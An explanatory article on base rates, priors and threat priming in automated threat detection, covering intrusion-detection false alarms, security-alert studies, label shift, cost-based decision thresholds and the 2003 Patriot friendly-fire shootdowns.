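# Base Rates, Threat Priming and Misclassification in Automated Threat Detection

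## Why can an accurate detector be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm?

Automated threat detection uses machines to find the few dangerous cases among many harmless ones. Air-defence batteries detect hostile missiles among friendly aircraft and airliners. Intrusion-detection systems detect break-ins among ordinary network activity, and AI companies run programs to detect people using their systems to do harm, or the systems acting against their developers' intentions. Any such detector can miss a threat or raise an alarm over something harmless. In air defence, a false alarm can kill. Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for a fighter.

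How far to trust an alarm depends on both the detector and how common threats are. The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the actual share of cases that are threats. The *prior* is the estimate of that share that a detector or its operators start with, before examining the evidence in a case. People rarely know the base rate while events are under way, so they judge alarms using a prior, which can be badly wrong.

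### Measuring a detector

In an invented example, a program checks logins to a company's network. Each login is a case, and a threat is a login by an intruder with a stolen password. The program gives each login a score for how unusual its hour, country and device are, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a fixed level, the *threshold*.

Two numbers describe the detector's performance at a given threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, here 95%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise one, here 1%. Lowering the threshold increases both rates, and a program that flagged every login would score 100% on both. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common threats are.

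To judge whether an alarm is likely to be real, the person on duty needs the detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real threats. The detection rate and false-positive rate are not enough to determine this. A tester can measure the detection rate using only intrusions and the false-positive rate using only harmless logins, but measuring precision requires both, in the proportions in which they occur in practice. Precision therefore depends on the program's surroundings as well as the program itself.

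### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the connection, and it is simplest in odds. If 1 case in 100 is a threat, the odds of a threat are 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the case is a threat than if it is harmless. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. In a medical example from Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, a tutorial from an online mathematics encyclopedia, a clinic screens a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones. Sick patients are three times as likely as healthy ones to turn a test stick black. Multiplying (1 : 4) by (3 : 1) gives posterior odds of (3 : 4), so three in every seven patients with a black stick are sick, or about 43%.

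For the login program, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. The table applies this ratio at three base rates, using each as the prior.

| Base rate | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Real alarms per million logins | False alarms per million logins | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 : 9,999 | 95 : 9,999 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
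| 1 in 100 | 1 : 99 | 95 : 99 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 : 9 | 95 : 9 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The program is the same in every row. At 1 in 10,000 it classifies 99% of logins correctly, which most people would call accurate, and about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. The harmless logins are simply so numerous that 1% of them swamps 95% of the intrusions. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide here in any case, since a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.)

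Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends taking logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition and gives a better feel for the strength of evidence. On that scale, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is four factors of ten below even odds, and the alarm raises the odds by just under two factors of ten. More evidence can make up the difference. If a second, equally good program also flags the login, and its mistakes are independent of the first program's, the odds rise by another factor of 95 and the probability of an intrusion reaches 47%. But independence is a strong condition. Two programs that both give foreign logins a high score will both flag an employee on holiday, and the second alarm then adds almost no evidence.

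This arithmetic gives the true precision only when the prior equals the base rate. An operator who assumes that 1 login in 10 is an intrusion will conclude that an alarm is 91% likely to be real. If the base rate is really 1 in 10,000, the correct figure is 0.9%. The operator has read the evidence and reasoned correctly, so the error comes entirely from the prior. A wrong prior can also cause the opposite error, with an operator dismissing alarms as 99% false when nine in ten are real.

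### How few false alarms does intrusion detection need?

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The installation produces about 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

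The prior odds are then about 1 to 50,000, so an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 50,000 for half the alarms to be real. A detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so nearly all of that ratio has to come from a very small false-positive rate, which Axelsson put at about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, precision is 66% with perfect detection and 58% with a more realistic detection rate of 70%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and precision falls to about 2% even if the detector misses nothing. The login program above, with its likelihood ratio of 95, would do worse still in this installation, with roughly one real alarm in 530.

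Axelsson compared the requirement with the few published tests of the time. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, came close to meeting the requirement. But these tests provided limited evidence. The largest, for the US defence research agency DARPA, used simulated traffic, and detection rates dropped sharply on attacks that were new to the systems.

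The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on assumed probabilities, which Axelsson described as subjective, and on a guess about how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Nobody had yet run experiments on that tolerance, so Axelsson borrowed from research on power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. A different installation would need a different figure, but whenever threats are rare, the false-positive rate limits a detector far more than the detection rate does. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) still count this constraint among the main causes of alert fatigue in their survey of 119 publications, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Analysts with alert fatigue have seen so many false alarms that they start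 to miss real ones.

### What security teams see in practice

Organisations seldom let outsiders study their alerts. One exception is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, where Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced an average of about 134,000 alerts a day in the first part of that period and about 25,000 a day in the second. For the 14.4 million alerts of the second part, from December 2020 to July 2022, the researchers worked out causes:

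| Cause of the alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

A benign trigger is an event that correctly matches a rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own scan for weak points. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, reports that practitioners attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

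The 0.01% amounts to 1,114 alerts, and 1,101 of them came from a single break-in through a database server with a missing password. Without that attack, the share would have been about 86 times smaller. The share also depends on what counts as a threat. Yang and colleagues count only successful intrusions as "true attacks"; if failed attempts are included, precision is at least 27%. They also warn against generalising from the centre, which is a research facility with a deliberately open network. Despite their number, the network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks over the four years.

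Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 alerts from one security tool at one company in one week. They attribute the general excess of false alerts to imperfect rules combined with a low base rate of attacks. Instead of applying a fixed threshold, their software ranks alerts by risk, and analysts work down the list until they run out of time. Averaged over eight datasets, the ranking placed a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time. That is a good ranking, but the 92% does not depend on the base rate, so when attacks are rare, the top of the list can still be mostly false alarms.

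Most organisations filter alerts in stages, and the precision of one stage is the base rate of the next, so test results for the later stages are easy to misread. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security alerts, an agent caught 461 of 475 real incidents and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases, so 84% of its alarms were real. But about 60% of the test cases were real incidents, and the agent's likelihood ratio was only about 3.6. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 0.04% in a queue where 1 alert in 10,000 belongs to a real attack.

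Staged filtering can still work. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors Uber's AI agents. One language model screens sessions quickly, a second investigates more slowly, and human analysts then review the sessions that remain. The analysts judged 34% of the sessions they received to be real threats and 17% to be real but not malicious, mostly the work of Uber's own security testers. The other 49% were false alarms, which is still about the level at which Axelsson expected most operators to have stopped trusting a device. The review queue also doesn't show what the filters dropped, and the system missed 14 of 42 attacks on the team's own benchmark.

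### Neglecting the prior, and trusting it too much

The *base-rate fallacy* in Axelsson's title is the mistake people make when they judge a case by the evidence alone and neglect the prior. Suppose a medical test is right for 99% of sick people and for 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Most people guess that a positive result means the patient is very probably ill, as if the accuracy of the test were the probability of the disease. The true probability is about 1%, a result that Axelsson admits to having found surprising too. In odds form, someone who treats a likelihood ratio of 99 as 99% certainty has in effect set the prior odds at 1 to 1, and so assumed that half the population is ill.

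The opposite error, which psychologists call conservatism, is to give the prior so much weight that even strong evidence hardly changes the judgement. An analyst makes this mistake if, after closing a thousand false alarms, they close the next one even though several unrelated sources confirm it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that acting on every signal wastes resources because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an alarm from the login program is 99% likely to be false, but the flagged login is still nearly a hundred times more likely to be an intrusion than one picked at random, so a two-minute check may well be worthwhile.

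Automated triage can also fail by dismissing too many alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested five versions of a language-model agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Every version missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and four of the five dismissed at least 88% of them when searches for related activity found nothing. An empty search is often weak evidence that an alert is harmless, because an attack may have left no trace where the agent looked. The experiment does not show whether the agents assumed too readily that alerts are harmless or misread the empty searches as proof.

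People also write the assumption of harmlessness into the detector itself. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, a circumstance in which the rule does not raise an alert. For example, one rule raises an alert when an account deletes the scheduled tasks of Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Defender upgrades also delete those tasks, so a maintainer excluded all machine accounts. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% are still in force after three years. An exclusion amounts to a prior of zero for the circumstance it covers, so no likelihood ratio, however large, can raise the probability of an attack above zero. Each exclusion may have been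 sensible when it was added, but an attacker can trigger 64.1% of those based on a file's path by choosing the right file name.

Warnings and recent attacks should change an observer's prior, but they can also distort judgement by changing how the observer reads the evidence, an effect called *threat priming*. A radar operator who has just heard of an attack is right to assume that threats are more common, but if the news also makes an ambiguous track look hostile, the operator has counted the news twice.

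The examples so far assume a fixed base rate, but even a small rise can greatly improve precision. By the formula in Axelsson's paper, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and perfect detection, a rise from 2 intrusions a day to 100, still only 0.1% of events, lifts precision from 2% to 50%. Axelsson himself doubted that the base rate would ever rise enough to matter, and suggested that intrusions would have to reach perhaps 30% of activity. Real surges can also include alerts that attackers didn't cause. In early 2022, when attackers were scanning the internet for a newly found flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, alerts at the Illinois centre peaked, and roughly 2.5 million of the Log4j alerts came from outside security firms that were testing the centre's defences with its agreement. An operator at such a moment has expectations formed in quieter days, a large number of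 alarms, and no direct way to see how many are real.

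## Does a surge of threats make a detector worse?

If threats become more common and nothing else changes, a detector's false positive and false negative rates stay the same, and a larger share of its alarms are real threats. It misses more threats only because there are more of them. When a surge does lead to misclassification, the cause is something other than the number of threats, such as a wrong prior or harmless cases that have started to look suspicious.

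### When only the base rate changes

Statisticians call such a change *label shift*, meaning that threats become more or less common while threats and harmless cases each look the same as before. Suppose that intrusions in the login example rise from 1 login in 10,000 to 1 in 100, but intruders use the same methods and employees log in as they always have. The program still raises an alarm on 95% of intrusions and 1% of harmless logins, because each rate describes one group and doesn't depend on the group's size. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common a class is, likewise relies on the fact that error rates measured on old data are good estimates for new data under label shift.

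| Per million logins | Calm (1 in 10,000) | Surge (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions caught | 95 | 9,500 |
| Intrusions missed | 5 | 500 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 49% |
| Chance that a login without an alarm is an intrusion | 1 in 198,000 | 1 in 1,960 |

The number of false alarms falls slightly, since there are fewer harmless logins to set them off. Misses grow a hundredfold, and the absence of an alarm becomes less reassuring. The same happens with medical tests. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, doctors can be surer of a positive result and less sure of a negative one as a disease spreads.

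A company that counts only its break-ins will conclude that the program has got worse. The program's overall accuracy also falls, from 99.0% in the calm period to 98.6% if the base rate reaches 1 in 10, simply because it errs more often on intrusions (5%) than on harmless logins (1%). Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

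### How strong must the evidence be?

An alarm still leaves someone to decide what to do. Suppose that the company can lock the account, which wastes $10 of working time if the user is an employee, and that an intrusion it fails to stop costs $1,000. A miss then costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of an intrusion given the evidence, leaving the account open has an expected cost of *p* × $1,000, and locking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $10. Locking is cheaper when

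*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the posterior odds, which by Bayes' rule equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the rule for when to act:

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − prior) / prior

The table gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed, in rounded figures.

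| Prior | Miss costs the same as a false alarm | Miss costs 10 times as much | Miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

At a prior of 1 in 10,000, the company needs a ratio of about 100 to justify locking an account. An alarm from the login program has a ratio of 95, which falls just short, though it could still justify something less disruptive, such as a phone call to the employee. At a prior of 1 in 100, the required ratio is about 1. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally probable from an intruder and an employee, so locking accounts based on it is no better than locking them at random.

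Random locking is reasonable if the surge is real, because each login then has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss. That is an expected loss of $10, about the cost of a lock. If the company is wrong about the surge and the base rate is still 1 in 10,000, random locking locks out 9,999 employees for every intruder and costs about $100,000 to prevent a $1,000 loss.

Weak evidence can also look strong. *Foundational Statistical Principles* describes a prostate cancer test that, at one cutoff, is positive for 98% of men with the disease and 84% of men without it. Despite the high detection rate, the likelihood ratio is under 1.2. At the 100-to-1 cost ratio, a prior of 1 in 100 would be enough to justify acting on a positive result.

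The rule comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) and recommends it for yes-or-no questions ranging from whether a patient has cancer to whether the pilot of an approaching plane means to attack a ship. Its version of the formula also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The theory places every case on a single scale of evidence, such as the pressure inside an eye when a doctor is looking for glaucoma. Healthy and diseased eyes overlap on the scale, so some errors remain wherever the doctor sets the threshold. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) points out that in aviation security, too, dangerous and harmless passengers will overlap on any predictive index, however accurate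 the algorithm.

Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse, without making the detector better or worse. In an illustration by Swets and colleagues, a strict reading of mammograms finds 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, while a lenient reading finds 95% and wrongly flags 50%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the lenient reading does less harm overall once more than about 2% of the women have cancer. A higher false-positive rate during a real surge may therefore be a sensible response to it.

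Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the equivalent rule for machine learning as a probability threshold. At the 100-to-1 cost ratio, the company should lock an account whenever the probability of an intrusion exceeds 1 in 101, so it will usually lock out an employee. With the costs and benefits Elkan assigns in an example about card fraud, a bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 4%, and a $100 purchase if it is above about 15%, even though purchases just above these thresholds are probably legitimate.

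Stated this way, the threshold depends only on the costs, and a surge changes the probability instead. Elkan proves a formula for updating that probability. In its simplest form, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old base-rate odds. If the base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the formula raises a flagged login's probability of being a threat from 0.9% to 49%, without any retraining. The proof assumes that only the base rate has changed.

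Anyone who uses the rule has to decide how bad each kind of error is, which is hard when errors cause deaths. Swets and colleagues note that it is enough to estimate how bad one kind is relative to the other. They also describe an alternative, which is to set the highest tolerable false-positive rate and detect as many threats as possible within it. The resulting threshold does not depend on a prior, so a false rumour of attacks cannot lower it, but it also does not adapt to a real surge.

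### A prior that lags or overshoots

A surge can lead to misclassification in five main ways. The prior may lag behind the base rate, or overshoot it. Harmless cases may begin to look different, or there may be many more of them. An observer may also count the news of the surge twice. The first two are forms of *prior drift*, a growing gap between the prior and the base rate, whichever of them has moved.

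A lagging prior causes misses. Suppose intrusions have risen to 1 login in 100, but the company still assumes 1 in 10,000. It still requires a likelihood ratio of 100, so it leaves every flagged account open. In each million logins, 9,500 intruders get in even though the program correctly flagged them, and the company loses $9.4 million more than if it had locked the flagged accounts.

A prior that overestimates the threat causes false alarms, even when the surge is real. If intrusions rise tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the company should lock an account when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 10. If it instead assumes 1 in 10, it will lock accounts at a ratio as low as 0.09, on evidence about ten times more common in employees' logins than in intruders'. A login with that ratio has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an intrusion, no higher than an average login before the surge.

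Developers can also build a prior that is too high into a detector before any surge begins. Threats are rare, so developers often train on a set that contains a much higher proportion of them than the real world does. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes this as a more frequent source of label shift in medicine than real changes in how common a disease is. A program trained on equal numbers of intrusions and harmless logins has, in effect, a prior of 1 in 2. Given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 95, it will report a 99% probability of an intrusion, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the correct figure is 9%. Developers can correct the error with Bayes' rule, without a new model, if they know the training mix.

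### When harmless cases start to look suspicious

In a crisis, harmless people change their behaviour too. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, tracked alerts from a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From three weeks before each hospital system's first Covid-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

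Wong and colleagues attribute the larger share to the cancellation of routine surgery, which left the wards with sicker patients on average. They did not measure the program's accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But sepsis is harder to detect on a ward full of seriously ill people who don't have it than on one where many patients are recovering from planned operations.

In the login example, an emergency might send employees home, where they log in at odd hours from unfamiliar devices. Suppose this raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% just as intrusions reach 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio of an alarm drops from 95 to 19, and precision is 16%. An operator who has correctly updated the prior but still uses the old error rates will believe precision is 49%.

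Researchers disagree about how often a detector's error rates stay the same when the base rate changes. Webb and Ting (2004), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argue against expecting this if a class contains subgroups that grow at different speeds, or if the features that the detector measures help to cause the outcome. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, reply that much depends on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. Whether a golfer plays depends on the weather and on having free time, so if golf becomes more common, one of these has probably changed, and a detector's error rates will change with it. An infection, by contrast, causes a fever. More people have a fever during an epidemic, but unless the organism mutates, each infected person is as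 likely to have one as before.

An attack causes its traces much as an infection causes a fever, so most threat detection is the more favourable case in this argument. However, Fawcett and Flach concede the point about subgroups and give mobile phone fraud as an example, since different groups of fraudsters behave differently and may multiply at different rates. Suppose that in calm times 90 of every 100 intruders guess passwords, and the login program catches them all, while the other 10 imitate the employee's habits, and it catches half. The overall detection rate is 95%. If a surge then brings 900 more imitators, and both kinds of intruder behave as before, the program catches 545 of 1,000 intrusions, a detection rate of 54.5%.

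Evidence from medicine suggests that such effects are common but often moderate. *Foundational Statistical Principles* treats a test's error rates as stable for practical purposes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* contradicts this, citing a review of 23 meta-analyses in which false-positive rates rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of prevalence. If the login program followed that pattern, its precision at a base rate of 1 in 100 would be 39% to 47% instead of 49%. But those figures come from comparing studies of different groups of patients, and a single detector in the middle of an attack might perform better or much worse.

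Adjusting for a new base rate is the wrong response to two other kinds of change. In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes but each piece of evidence still means what it did before. There may be more logins at night, for instance, while any given night-time login is as likely to be an intrusion as before. The old probabilities are still right, and an operator who adjusts them for a new base rate will make them wrong. In *concept shift*, the evidence changes meaning. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of hazy patches on chest X-rays, some of which doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label Covid-19 afterwards. A new prior can't correct for that, because the likelihood ratios are out of date.

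### More traffic, more errors

Even a tiny false-positive rate produces many errors when there are enough harmless cases. Suppose an air-defence system mistakes 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000 for an enemy. With 100 friendly flights a day, it would make that mistake about once every 100 days. In a war with 2,000 friendly flights a day, it would make it about once every five days.

Suppose that enemy flights in the same war rise from one a day to five, while friendly traffic grows twentyfold. Attacks are five times as frequent, but the share of aircraft that are hostile has fallen from 1% to 0.25%. A commander who raises the prior because of the extra attacks moves it in the wrong direction. If the system detects every enemy aircraft, its precision is still high, with 96% of alarms correct, but it flags a friendly crew as hostile every five days.

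### Counting a warning twice

Threat priming leads an observer to count a warning twice, once in the prior, where it belongs, and again when interpreting the evidence. Suppose a warning properly raises a radar operator's prior from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. An aircraft then appears on a track that is three times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, so the probability of an attack is about 3%. If the warning also makes the track look 300 times as likely from an attacker, the operator will estimate the probability at about 75%. The operator will probably not notice the error, because the track itself seems to be strong evidence.

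Swets and colleagues note that including the same information twice doubles its impact and distorts the estimate. An example from *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) helps show what news of a threat should change. A scowl may mean anger or only concentration, and an observer deciding which it is should consider how common angry people are, how bad each mistake would be, and how alike angry and concentrating faces look. News of a fight nearby is a good reason to revise the estimate of how common angry people are, and perhaps how bad each mistake would be, but it doesn't change how alike the faces look. Experiments on expectation have tried to separate changes in people's willingness to report a threat from changes in what they perceive.

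Double counting can also happen when a machine and its operator both adjust for the same surge. Suppose the login program has already taken a surge into account and reports a 49% chance of an intrusion. A security officer who has read about the surge might assume the program hasn't accounted for it and raise the odds by the same factor again, which gives 99%. To prevent this, the officer needs to know which prior the program used.

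### One prior for each place, time and kind of threat

A surge seldom affects all logins equally. Suppose that intruders target the payroll department at night. Of a million logins, 1,000 are intrusions, and 900 of those are among 10,000 night-time payroll logins. The overall base rate is 1 in 1,000, but the rate is 9% for payroll at night and about 1 in 9,900 everywhere else. A single prior of 1 in 1,000 is therefore too low for the night-time payroll logins and too high for the rest. It gives every alarm a 9% chance of being an intrusion, when the correct figures are 90% for payroll at night and 1% elsewhere.

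The same goes for kinds of threat. A wave of stolen passwords is a reason to suspect unfamiliar logins, but it has little bearing on whether an attachment contains a virus. The right prior also changes with time. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures and changes in population among the reasons a disease's prevalence varies, and recommends adjusting either the probabilities or the threshold when it does.

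Narrower categories each contain fewer confirmed threats from which to estimate a base rate, and they make it easier to count evidence twice. For example, the login program already treats an unusual hour as suspicious. If the company also uses a higher prior at night, the hour counts twice against a night-time login, unless the company recalculates the likelihood ratio of an alarm using night-time logins alone.

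### The return to calm

When a surge ends, the prior that was right during it is too high. The damage depends on which evidence people have become used to acting on. Suppose that half of all intrusions and a quarter of harmless logins happen outside office hours, which makes an out-of-hours login a weak sign of intrusion, with a likelihood ratio of 2. During the surge, when 1 login in 100 is an intrusion, a company that ignores this sign because its prior is out of date loses about $2.5 million per million logins compared with one that acts on it. Once the base rate is back to 1 in 10,000, a company that still acts on the sign loses about $2.4 million per million logins compared with one that ignores it.

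Continuing to act on strong evidence after a surge ends does much less harm. If the company still locks accounts only when the login program raises an alarm, it loses about $5,000 per million logins once the surge is over. The danger is in continuing to act on weak signs that seemed good enough during the surge, and it is greater where acting on a false alarm does more harm than locking an account.

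The end of a surge is also harder to notice than the beginning. People remember a successful attack, but a lull could mean either that the threat has passed or that the enemy is preparing another attack. The number of alarms is a poor guide because false alarms continue after the surge ends. In the login example, a hundredfold rise in intrusions raises the number of alarms from about 10,100 per million logins to 19,400. When intrusions then fall by 99%, alarms fall by less than half. Statistical methods can correct alarm counts for known error rates, but checking the result requires confirmed cases, which are scarce. If operators respond to each alarm by destroying the target, they may learn too late whether it was a threat.

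## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Between those losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The military term for destroying one's own or allied forces by mistake is *fratricide*.

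According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the Patriot crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no air-defence role except to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot batteries shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 because in each case a Patriot system had labelled something as a missile. A wrong prior explains much of the Tornado's loss but less of the F/A-18's.

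### How a battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station, a truck-mounted cabin where the crew sits at consoles. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter, describes the steps from detection to firing. The radar searches the sky and follows each object it detects, producing a record of its movement called a *track*. The control station's computer processes the tracks, and each is labelled unknown, friendly or hostile. The battery may fire at a hostile one. Each battery is under a battalion command centre, which links several batteries to each other and to the rest of the forces.

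A Patriot battery has to determine what an object is and whose it is. Speed, height and path help distinguish an aircraft from a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. To check whether an aircraft is friendly, the battery uses IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system in which it sends a query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would find it hard to fake. The lack of a reply is more ambiguous, because it could mean the object is a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

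Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, nearly anything falling towards Safeguard would have been hostile. Patriot operates lower in the sky, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are much easier to confuse.

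When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for people to work through each step of the engagement themselves.

### The Tornado

The official British account of the loss of Tornado ZG710 is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the aircraft was returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator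 instantly.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. FlightGlobal reported that the crew was watching up to 50 tracks, so even a minute was short. The board of inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

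The battery had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before. That might have primed the crew to expect another attack, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and the label on the display came from the computer.

The crew also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had no wider picture of the airspace that could have shown a friendly aircraft returning. It also hadn't loaded the Mode 1 codes, perhaps for the same reason.

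The Tornado's ground crew had tested its encrypted IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen did not know they needed to follow the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF.

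US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". It found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy and locked on to it. The crew had reportedly left the battery on automatic while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one, according to the Defense Science Board, and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

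The pilot's mistake is also a problem of base rates. An article about the incident on the website Trench Art quotes an F-16 pilot who complained that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis". If friendly radars lock on to aircraft about as often as enemy ones do, a lock is very weak evidence of an enemy.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they let batteries keep the software in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

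On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, heading back to their aircraft carrier, when a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The launchers had been kept out of ready status as a safeguard, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order amounted to an order to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

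According to Hawley, there was no missile, only a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes an Army history of the campaign that also lists interference as a possible contributor.

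Central Command's summary differs on both points. According to the summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the batteries mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. The summary did not explain how anyone could confuse an aircraft with a missile.

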